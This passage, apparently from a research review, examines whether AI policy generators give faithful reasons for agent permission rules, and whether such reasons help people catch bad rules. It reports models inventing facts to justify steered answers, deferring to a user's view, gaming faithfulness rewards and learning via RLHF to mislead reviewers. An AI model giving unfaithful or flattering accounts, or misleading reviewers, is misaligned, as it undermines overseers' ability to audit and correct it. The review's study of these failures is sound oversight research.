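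Next the researchers added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more reliably than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. When the answer flipped, the model sometimes made up a fact to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Fairly often it both made up facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

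This is the most direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer first and argue for it afterwards, but it has limits. The researchers kept intervening until the final word, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. The models were also small and had not been specially trained to reason. On the one reasoning model they tried, Cox and colleagues could predict the answer to some extent but had little success in changing it.

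Writing a policy involves both kinds of task. Whether to allow `delete_email` at all is a yes-or-no question that a model may well settle as it reads the request. Working out which of the past week's transactions could justify a refund is closer to deduction, so a rationale written first is more likely to shape that part of the policy.

### Reports that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a different kind of self-report, models' ratings of their own strain. In 200 runs, four leading models of late 2025 tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. They rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each tool call. They could also use a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning them to a neutral state, though it did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, even though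 the task was still impossible. A neutral tool had a smaller effect.

These ratings described a condition, not the reasons for a decision, so they don't show that a model would misreport why it wrote a rule. Szeider also allows that the wording might have changed some internal state, which the ratings then tracked accurately. Either way, the ratings were useless as a measure of progress on the task.

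When Szeider varied the tool's description and its response separately, the description alone reproduced the full effect. Policy generators also read tool descriptions, as part of their trusted context. A vendor that describes its file-sharing tool as "secure" might therefore get both a looser rule and a reassuring reason for it, with nothing in the reason to show that the word came from the vendor. This would need to be tested, for instance by giving the generator the same tool with a plainer description.

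### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to how researchers interpret hint tests. A model's answer comes from an enormous number of small computations, and any readable account must omit most of them. So an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then tested the same chains of thought in other ways. When they replaced the text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the model had been using the text. They also trained models to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains of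 thought they could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

They also measured how a hint's influence reaches the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The researchers combined prompts with and without the hint with reasoning that the model had written with and without it:

direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

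indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

"Old reasoning" is what the model wrote without the hint, and "new reasoning" is what it wrote when given the hint, without mentioning it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is normally 10%. If it rises to 40% when the hint appears beside the old reasoning, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If it rises to 35% when the new reasoning appears without the hint, the indirect effect is 25 points. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the researchers found an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, and in several of their tests on two larger models. In those cases the reasoning helped produce the answer.

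Zaman and Srivastava's remaining argument is weaker. They sampled many responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, that chance approached 90% at sixteen responses, which they take as a sign that the model could report the hint but often ran out of room. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in one response out of ten would reach 81% at sixteen responses (1 − 0.9¹⁶). They reply that random mentions should raise the chance similarly for every kind of hint, but it barely rose for two subtler ones. It would also barely rise if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

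The model they used to detect mentions found only 31% of the mentions that people found. They reran some of the tests on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

They are right that omitting a cause is different from inventing one. Their view resembles the Supreme Court's in the census case, where an official could leave out most of her reasons if the one she gave had played a part. That standard suits a user who wants to know whether the stated reason influenced the decision at all, but not an auditor who is trying to repair the generator. If the example policies produced a ban, an auditor given a reason that omits them will look in the wrong place, whether one calls the reason unfaithful or incomplete. Users also see a single reason rather than the best of sixteen.

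*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes studying what a model leaves out of its reasoning by restarting it from different points in that reasoning and measuring how the distribution of answers changes. This could show whether an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning all at once or a little at each step. If the effect is gradual, no single sentence would be false, and a reader could check every one without finding the hint's influence.

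### Explanations that predict behavior

The strongest evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from tests of *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in other cases. If a model's stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, an observer should be able to predict that the model would decide differently about a much younger patient.

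Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests stop working as models get better at ignoring hints, whereas every model changes its answer when the relevant facts change. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were short profiles of patients, employees or bank customers, and the two in each pair differed in one or two features. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second case, once with the tested model's explanation and once without.

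Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because an observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it. The observer's error rate falls from 20% to 14%, a reduction of 30%, so the normalized gain is 0.30. The same 6-point improvement from 50% to 56% would give a normalized gain of only 0.12. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

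Nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question, which limits the possible score. The researchers estimated this limit for two models by sampling each many times. One scored 0.36 out of a possible 0.78 and the other 0.35 out of a possible 0.91. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything about the model that wrote it, since any sensible discussion of heart disease makes a diagnosis easier to predict. To check, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in all five model families, which is evidence that they contain some information about the models' workings that outsiders lack. In the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 0.36 with a model's own explanation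 and 0.32 with another model's, so close to nine-tenths of the benefit was available without any inside knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, which the average does not show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the neutral-sounding principle it had given was plainly not what decided the case. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with a normalized gain of 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diagnosing diabetes.

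A policy generator's reasons are usually much shorter than the explanations in such studies. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a brief explanation written after the answer with a chain of thought written before it. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an observer predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The brief explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points, and the chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24 points.

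This result is discouraging because the brief explanation is close in form to Conseca's one-sentence reasons. But the test put the brief explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers picked the second question at random from the same passage, and a sentence explaining one answer may have no bearing on the next. Much of the chain of thought's advantage also came from the information it contained about the passage, because one model's chains of thought improved predictions of other models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 points for its own.

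*Position* (2026) treats several tests of faithfulness as tests of self-consistency. In its version of the prediction test, a researcher changes the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought, then checks whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. A model could pass even if its internal workings looked nothing like its explanation. That is a problem for someone who wants to understand those workings, but it matters much less to a user deciding whether to trust a future policy, who mainly needs reasons that correctly predict when a rule will change.

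### From exam questions to rules

None of these experiments tested the reasons a policy generator gives for its rules. The trials of Conseca and Sapien didn't either, because they counted finished tasks and successful attacks. The percentages above therefore don't show how often such reasons are faithful, and there are grounds for expecting either a higher or a lower rate.

Researchers design hints to pull a model away from the answer it would otherwise give. Most requests to a policy generator contain no such hint, and the reason for a rule is often obvious from the request. A generator also has to justify each rule, whereas a model answering an exam question may never mention its influences because nobody asked. But a policy has dozens of parts, unlike a multiple-choice answer picked from a short list, so a single sentence of explanation could accurately report the reason for the ban on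 deletion and omit where the pattern for email addresses came from. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure from choices between two options to free text remains an open problem.

However, a policy is easier to measure than most free text. It either allows a given tool or doesn't, and a solver like Progent's can compare the calls that two policies allow, no matter how differently the model worded them. This makes it practical to use the methods above on policies.

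The stated reason for the invented ban on cancelling room bookings is that the task needs no cancellations. To test this reason, a tester could run the generator 100 times on the original request, 100 times on paraphrases of it, and 100 times on a request to move the review to a bigger room, which does require a cancellation. The paraphrases supply the baseline that Yang and colleagues recommend. If the ban appears 97, 95 and 4 times, respectively, the reason has predicted the generator's behavior well. If it appears 97, 95 and 93 times, something other than the stated reason is producing the ban.

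The tester could then remove the example policies to see whether they caused the ban. Changing one thing at a time can mislead here, because the ban may have two causes, each sufficient on its own. The generator may still write the ban when asked for the bigger room, which requires a cancellation, because the examples are still there. It may also still write the ban when only the examples are removed, because the original request requires no cancellation. The tester should therefore also make both changes in the same run. If the ban disappears only then, the stated reason was a real cause of the ban but not the only one.

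## Can models be made to give truer reasons?

Developers can also use the experiments that expose false reasons to help train models not to give them, by rewarding a model for mentioning whatever changed its answer. Several teams tried versions of this in 2025 and 2026, using exam questions, everyday puzzles and chat requests rather than safety policies. Explanations became much more faithful about the kinds of influence the training covered, but often improved little for other kinds.

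### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, start with a question that a model has already answered and insert something into it. The insertion is either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C. The method then has three steps:

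1. The model answers the altered question. If the answer changes, the insertion was influential (I = 1). Otherwise, I = 0.
2. The model explains its new answer, and a program searches the explanation for the insertion. If it finds the insertion, M = 1. Otherwise, M = 0.
3. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if M = I, and 0 if not.

The model writes sixteen explanations per question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An explanation gets the same reward for leaving out an insertion that had no effect as for mentioning one that did. Half of the examples contain an influential insertion, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets only half the possible reward.

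The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on questions about logical inference and social situations, then tested them on new questions of the same types and on two unfamiliar question sets. The score is the correlation between I and M. A score of 0 means that mentions are uncorrelated with influence, and 1 means that they match perfectly. For a model that mentions the insertion half the time, a score of 0.66 means I and M agree in about 83% of cases.

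| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before and after | New tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training on random words barely helped on new tasks. Training on opinions carried over partly for Llama and fully for Qwen, but there may be a simple explanation. The inserted opinions always supported a wrong answer, so a model that agreed with the teacher had probably been swayed. A model could score well by mentioning the teacher whenever it agreed with him, without any insight into how it had reached its answer.

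Training on one kind of insertion also did little for the other. The clearest gain on familiar tasks was for Llama, which rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words after training on opinions. (The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to opinions, but its table of results shows the reverse.)

Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this on familiar tasks, but they still failed to mention the insertion's influence when asked to explain an answer. A developer who wants better reasons from a policy generator should therefore train it on the reasons themselves.

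One weakness of the method is that it measures influence only once, on the original model. Training changes the model, so a word that used to change its answer may no longer do so. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the same difficulty as a fixed-point problem. Its researchers trained four models on records of their own behavior, and the training changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that self-explanations can keep up with changing behavior even when the training labels stay fixed.

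Another approach is to leave the explaining to a separate add-on. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training a single add-on across many models with known, planted behaviors, so that a model with the add-on describes its own behaviors. A company could attach something like this to its policy generator for audits and leave the generator unchanged.

### Larger models and more varied influences

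*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains much larger models that reason before they answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without a planted cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's role and is then trained on the rewritten version.

After training, the model can be frank about deferring to a user. One user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and said she thought it wasn't. The model reasoned that it probably was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and told her it wasn't. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

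Asking a model for honesty worked less well than training it. Hase and Potts tried several prompts on one model, including one that described the test it would face. With the best prompt, the model still scored 25 points below the trained version on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. Adding "give your real reason" to a policy generator's instructions is therefore unlikely to be enough.

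Training did little for cues that count against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The combined score rose from 53 to 57 for these cues, and from 34 to 72 for cues that favour an answer. This is a concern for safety policies because much of what shapes them counts against an action, such as a warning that a tool deletes files permanently.

Gains were also small when the researchers replaced planted cues with ordinary changes to the question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets this was because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its explanations got better. These ordinary changes are closer to what the user of a policy generator cares about, since each new request will have different facts.

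Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found a similar limit with much simpler explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected its classification, then trained models to name that word. When the larger of their two models judged whether a message was positive or negative, blanking out the word it named changed its judgment 14% of the time before training and about 26% after, so most of its explanations still failed the test. The improvement reliably carried over to new tasks only when models listed important words, not when they blanked out or replaced words in the text themselves.

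The most varied tests come from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They had an AI agent look for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although they weren't a maximum and a minimum, and a model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

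Models trained on these experiments became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behavior, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weaker models predict what would happen but misled stronger ones, because they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. A policy generator trained to write explanations this way might produce reasons that sound more impressive but are no truer.

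Karvonen and colleagues also trained one model to predict another's behavior, and it did as well as the model predicting its own. So a company might get equally good predictions of when the generator's rules will change from a separate model trained on records of the generator's behavior.

### Making a model's description match its behavior

Another approach compares a model's general description of itself with what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how it handles a type of request, such as one involving discrimination, and separately give it a request of that type. A judge scores whether the response follows the rule the model stated. Training rewards agreement, which can change the description, the behavior, or both.

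The researchers first tried this on imaginary coins, where they could check the descriptions exactly. They trained a small Llama model to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with a different bias. For half of the coins, the training data contained only sequences of flips, never the bias. They then trained the model to state the biases of 40 of these coins, rewarding it more when a stated bias fitted the flips it produced. On the other ten, the match between stated and actual bias rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training on the correct biases worked about equally well.

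They then trained the same kind of model on 756 requests that tested its safety rules. Before training, its descriptions didn't help an outside model predict which of 400 borderline requests it would refuse. The normalized gain, the measure Mayne and colleagues used, was −0.09. After the researchers trained only the descriptions, the gain was 0.81.

Training only the behavior made the model safer but harder to predict from its descriptions. Attempts to get harmful responses succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, but the normalized gain fell to −0.29. The model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Training both the behavior and the descriptions gave a normalized gain of 0.66, and attempts to get harmful responses succeeded 3.5% of the time.

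For a policy generator, the equivalent would be to ask it when it lets agents delete files, then compare its answer with the policies it writes. An auditor who wants to know how the generator behaves now should train only the generator's description of its behavior. A company that wants policies to match the description should train the behavior, but that wouldn't show whether the description was true of earlier policies.

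### Does it help to write the reason first?

Conseca's generator writes each reason after its rule, while Sapien's appears to draft its rationale first. A reason written first can influence the rule, but it may not, and it may leave out other things that affected the rule.

The training experiments suggest that whether a model gives its reasons before or after its answer matters less than one might expect. Hase and Potts's models reasoned first, but until they were trained, their reasoning on the logic questions revealed only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. Cheah and colleagues' models explained themselves after answering, and training still made their explanations more faithful.

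To check whether a reason written before a rule affects the rule, a tester can replace the reason and have the model write the rule again. In the room-booking example, the new reason could say that the agent may need to cancel a clashing booking. If the model still bans cancellations, the original reason probably didn't produce the ban. With a reasoning model, the tester would also have to replace the chain of thought, which comes before both the reason and the rule.

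A reason written after the rule is more likely to fit it, because the model can describe what it has just written. A reason written before the time limit would say that the meeting lasts an hour, but the model could then set the limit to 600 minutes. A description written afterwards might say that the agent can book the room for ten hours, which a user would probably notice. So it seems sensible to ask for the purpose before the rule and a plain description after it. If a later review changes the rule, as Sapien's may, the generator should rewrite the description.

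### A counterfactual test for a policy generator

Whichever order the generator uses, a tester can check its reason by changing the facts. Suppose a user asks an agent to share slides with two colleagues. The generator lets `share_file` add anyone at the company and gives as its reason that the user is sharing the slides with colleagues. The vendor's documentation describes the tool as "secure", but the generator doesn't mention this in its reason.

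The tester runs the generator twenty times under each of three conditions and counts how often the rule differs from the original. All the numbers are invented.

| What the tester changes | Runs in which the rule changes |
|---|---|
| A fact the reason cites: the slides now go to an outside supplier | 18 of 20 |
| A fact the reason doesn't cite: the documentation no longer says "secure" | 12 of 20 |
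| Nothing | 2 of 20 |

The unchanged runs are necessary because they show how often the rule changes by chance, here in 2 runs out of 20. If it had changed in 12, the tester would have no evidence that the word "secure" mattered.

The difference between 18 and 2 shows that the recipients affect the rule, so the stated reason is a real influence. If changing the recipients had altered the rule in only 3 runs, the tester should have doubted the reason.

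The gap between 12 and 2 shows that the reason is incomplete. If the word "secure" had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. Without the word, the generator may usually limit sharing to the two colleagues in the request. If so, the vendor's description has loosened a security rule.

Comparing 18 with 12 is less useful. The gap doesn't clearly show that the recipients matter more than the vendor's word, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The two edits also differ in size, since replacing the recipients changes the whole task and removing "secure" changes one word.

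The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a change, including its direction. The stated reason implies that the generator should allow sharing with the supplier once the user asks for it. If the generator instead bans all sharing, the rule has changed, but not in the way the reason implies, so the tester should count those runs separately.

Karvonen and colleagues use a similar design, with thirty runs per prompt. They count an edit as changing a behavior if it shifts the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15. By that standard, both edits in the example changed the rule, with shifts of 80 and 50 points.

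At Sapien's average speed on Toolathlon, sixty runs would take about two and a half hours one after another, and much less in parallel. That is too slow for every request but well worth it for a rule that will last for months. Knowing which uncited facts to change is harder. Karvonen and colleagues have a model propose and test 5 to 15 edits for each behavior, which costs about one or two dollars, and a company could do the same for its important rules.

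### Learning to pass the test

A model trained on a measure of faithfulness may learn to score well on it without becoming more faithful. One of Cheah and colleagues' published examples shows how. In the question, Remy was in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options made Llama switch to a different option, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate.

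After training, Llama's explanation earned the full reward because it included "tutorially", the only thing the program had searched for. But the explanation didn't mention that the word had affected the answer. It also contradicted the answer with the claim that Remy would carry on *without* worrying about accuracy.

The researchers looked for two kinds of cheating. They found no sign that models were copying more of the question to get credit for a mention, but explanations got shorter, especially those that left out the insertion. Neither check would have caught the explanation about Remy.

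Pres and colleagues had a different problem. In early attempts, their models often ended up giving "be safe" as their principle in every situation, which is hard to contradict and useless for predicting anything. To fix this, the researchers asked for concrete rules, penalized needless refusals and used a jury of eight judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, expecting that a vague rule would make the judges disagree.

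Some odd rules still passed the judges' review. One user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. After training on descriptions alone, the model wrote the policy. Its stated rule for requests about human control of AI was that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. All eight judges accepted that the response followed the rule, though their instructions were to reject any rule on a different topic. The new rule at least contains no false promise of restraint, but it doesn't describe how the model handles requests for control.

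This also makes one of the paper's main results harder to interpret. An outside model read the descriptions and wrote requests that the trained model should refuse. The trained model's refusal rate on these requests rose from 36% to 92%. But a description that mentions only extreme harms tends to lead to extreme requests, which are easier to recognise and refuse. The test with 400 borderline requests is more convincing because the researchers didn't base those requests on the descriptions.

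A policy generator could learn similar tricks. It could give reasons like "Unnecessary tools are risky", which would fit almost any ban and cites no specific fact that a tester could change. The generator could also make its reasons accurate by writing cruder policies. If it banned email in every task and said so, its reasons would predict its rules perfectly, but its agents couldn't answer mail. Any reward for faithful reasons therefore has to come with a reward for policies that let the agent finish its work.

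The researchers have some replies to the general worry. Hase and Potts penalize false admissions as well as omissions, and test with cues the models never saw in training. Their largest model's combined score on those new cues rose from 35 to 70. Doi and colleagues point out that a model trained to pick out emotional words such as "hate" picked out names such as "Iraq" and "Google" when it switched to classifying news. This suggests it hadn't just memorized a list, but anyone guessing which words mattered would probably choose those names too.

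*Position*, whose writers include most of the *Self-CTRL* team, concedes that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, and that the danger grows when people judge the explanations, because they fall for persuasive ones. It recommends combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift. It also argues that deception is harder to sustain when the checks cover a wide enough range of situations. It suggests that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive, but this assumes that the training has already worked.

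The argument for wide coverage is more practical. A company could train its generator with planted opinions and random words, then audit it with changes left out of training, such as removing an example policy or rewriting a vendor's description of a tool. If the company later trains the generator on the audit results, the auditor will need new changes.

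## Do stated reasons help people catch bad rules?

A truthful reason might help a reviewer notice a bad rule, but it could also make the reviewer more willing to approve it. Nobody seems to have tested this with agent policies, so the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of requests and advice.

### The photocopier experiment

The most famous evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from a university library in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter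 had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it made no difference when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to small requests out of habit and start to think when agreeing would take some effort. If so, people may approve permission prompts out of habit, because approving one takes a single click even when the action could empty a bank account.

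However, the experiment is weak evidence, partly because the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Gelman (2024) calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the empty reason's effect on small favours was 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. For the theory to hold, the effect must also be bigger for small favours than for large ones. That difference was 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be due to chance.

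*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reused the original requests in two studies, of 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the result. They were only partial replications because Folkes also changed some of the wording. According to Gelman, Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one in popular retellings.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a program that recommended food and gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations earned about as much trust as the real ones. But the groups were tiny, and trusting a recommender differs from approving a dangerous action. An empty reason may plausibly make people more willing to approve a rule, but these studies don't establish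 that.

### When explanations help people reject bad advice

Larger experiments have tested explanations of an AI system's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI that helped them was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when it showed only its answer and its confidence, and 88% when it also gave an explanation, which was not a significant difference.

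The explanations still changed what people did. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easier to spot.

Of the three tasks, the logic questions are the most similar to evaluating a policy, because each explanation was a written argument. Only 2% of participants reported using the argument to check the AI's answer, compared with 17% on the reviews, where the explanation highlighted words in the text. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking an argument took more work.

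Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of effort in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the exit from a maze and was right 80% of the time. For some people it also highlighted its route. The highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it made them less likely to accept one on the largest mazes, which were very tedious to solve by hand. A route written out as "left, up, right, up" didn't help, presumably because following it took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones.

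These results suggest that an explanation helps when checking it is much easier than working out the answer. But the mazes made checking easy, because every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall. The reason given for a bad rule often has no such visible mistake, as with the email ban that ruined the to-do-list task.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar conclusion from 29 published results. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. The split is suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, knowing how each had turned out. Still, their account fits both the mazes and the logic questions.

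Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone judging a single answer. This supports giving approvers a different kind of reason than auditors need. In the room-booking example, it would help an approver most to see the request's words "from two to three o'clock" beside "longest booking allowed: 10 hours". The approver can compare the two in a few seconds, without knowing what led the generator to its rule. A reason such as "long bookings inconvenience other teams" is true but gives the approver nothing to compare with the 10-hour limit.

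### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on reviewers' ratings. If reviewers approve whatever sounds convincing, the model could learn to be convincing instead of correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people catch models' wrong answers before and after the models are trained on human feedback. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the stories and by 18 percentage points on the programs. The trained models made up evidence or picked it selectively, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

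*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious flaws in the original study's training. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests on people. The original study therefore shows that models can learn to mislead reviewers, but not that ordinary training teaches them to.

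Its flaws also resemble how people approve policies, since a user who doesn't know what the tools do is much like a judge who hasn't read the story. If a company trained its generator on such approvals, it would reward reasons for how they sound. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, not paid raters, has made real products misleading. A company would do better to reward the generator for completed tasks and blocked attacks, which don't depend on whether anyone liked the explanation.

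### Approval out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic later reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, and a careful person would approve them too, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The test in which 13.6% of paid testers caught a planted dangerous command is much better evidence. The catch rate fell over a session, which suggests fatigue, though testers who got through fifty prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

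Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not significant.

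Knowing about the risks wasn't linked to closer review either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and can't show what caused the difference, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about risks makes them better reviewers.

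Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on factors such as trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. If someone approves every request to send a file at the end of a long day, a policy generator that learns from past choices could make that permission permanent and give the user's preference as its reason.

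One remedy is to have people decide on a policy once instead of deciding on every action. Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of plans offers some support, but Salerno and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from an experiment by Yan. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each one, relying on a model to review them, or writing their own policies about consequences. The policies people wrote blocked fewer of the actions in which the agent overstepped than either alternative. Reviewing a policy may be easier than writing one, but a company shouldn't assume that people will review well just because they review less often.

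### How many policies can people check?

If a company's agents receive 10,000 new policies a day, reading them all at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. Most companies would check a random sample instead.

If a share *b* of the policies is bad and reviewers notice a share *d* of the bad ones they read, each check has a probability of *bd* of finding a bad policy. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

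n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − bd)

If 1% of the policies are bad and reviewers notice every bad one they see, they need to read 299 randomly chosen policies to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one bad one. If they notice only half of the bad ones they see, they need to read 598. The table also includes two lower detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, the testers' overall rate and their rate after fifty or more prompts.

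| Share of bad policies that reviewers notice | Checks needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 50% | 598 | 20 hours |
| 13.6% | 2,202 | 73 hours |
| 5% | 5,990 | 200 hours |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because reviewing a policy is a different job from answering a prompt. But they do show that the value of checking a sample depends on how carefully people read it. A company can measure this by planting bad policies in the sample and counting how many its reviewers find.

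Reviewers can also use the formula to judge whether reasons are worth reading. If reasons raise the share of bad policies that reviewers notice from 50% to 80%, the number of checks needed falls from 598 to 373. Even if reading the reasons adds a minute to each check, the total time falls from about 20 hours to 19. If reassuring reasons lower the share to 30%, the number of checks needed rises to 998, even if the reasons take no time to read.

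Sampling can show whether the generator has a problem, but it misses most of the bad policies. On a day with 100 bad policies, a sample of 299 will contain about three, and agents will run under the other 97 unless somebody traces the cause. Sampling also works poorly for rare faults, because finding a fault that affects one policy in a thousand takes 2,995 checks, even with perfect reviewers.

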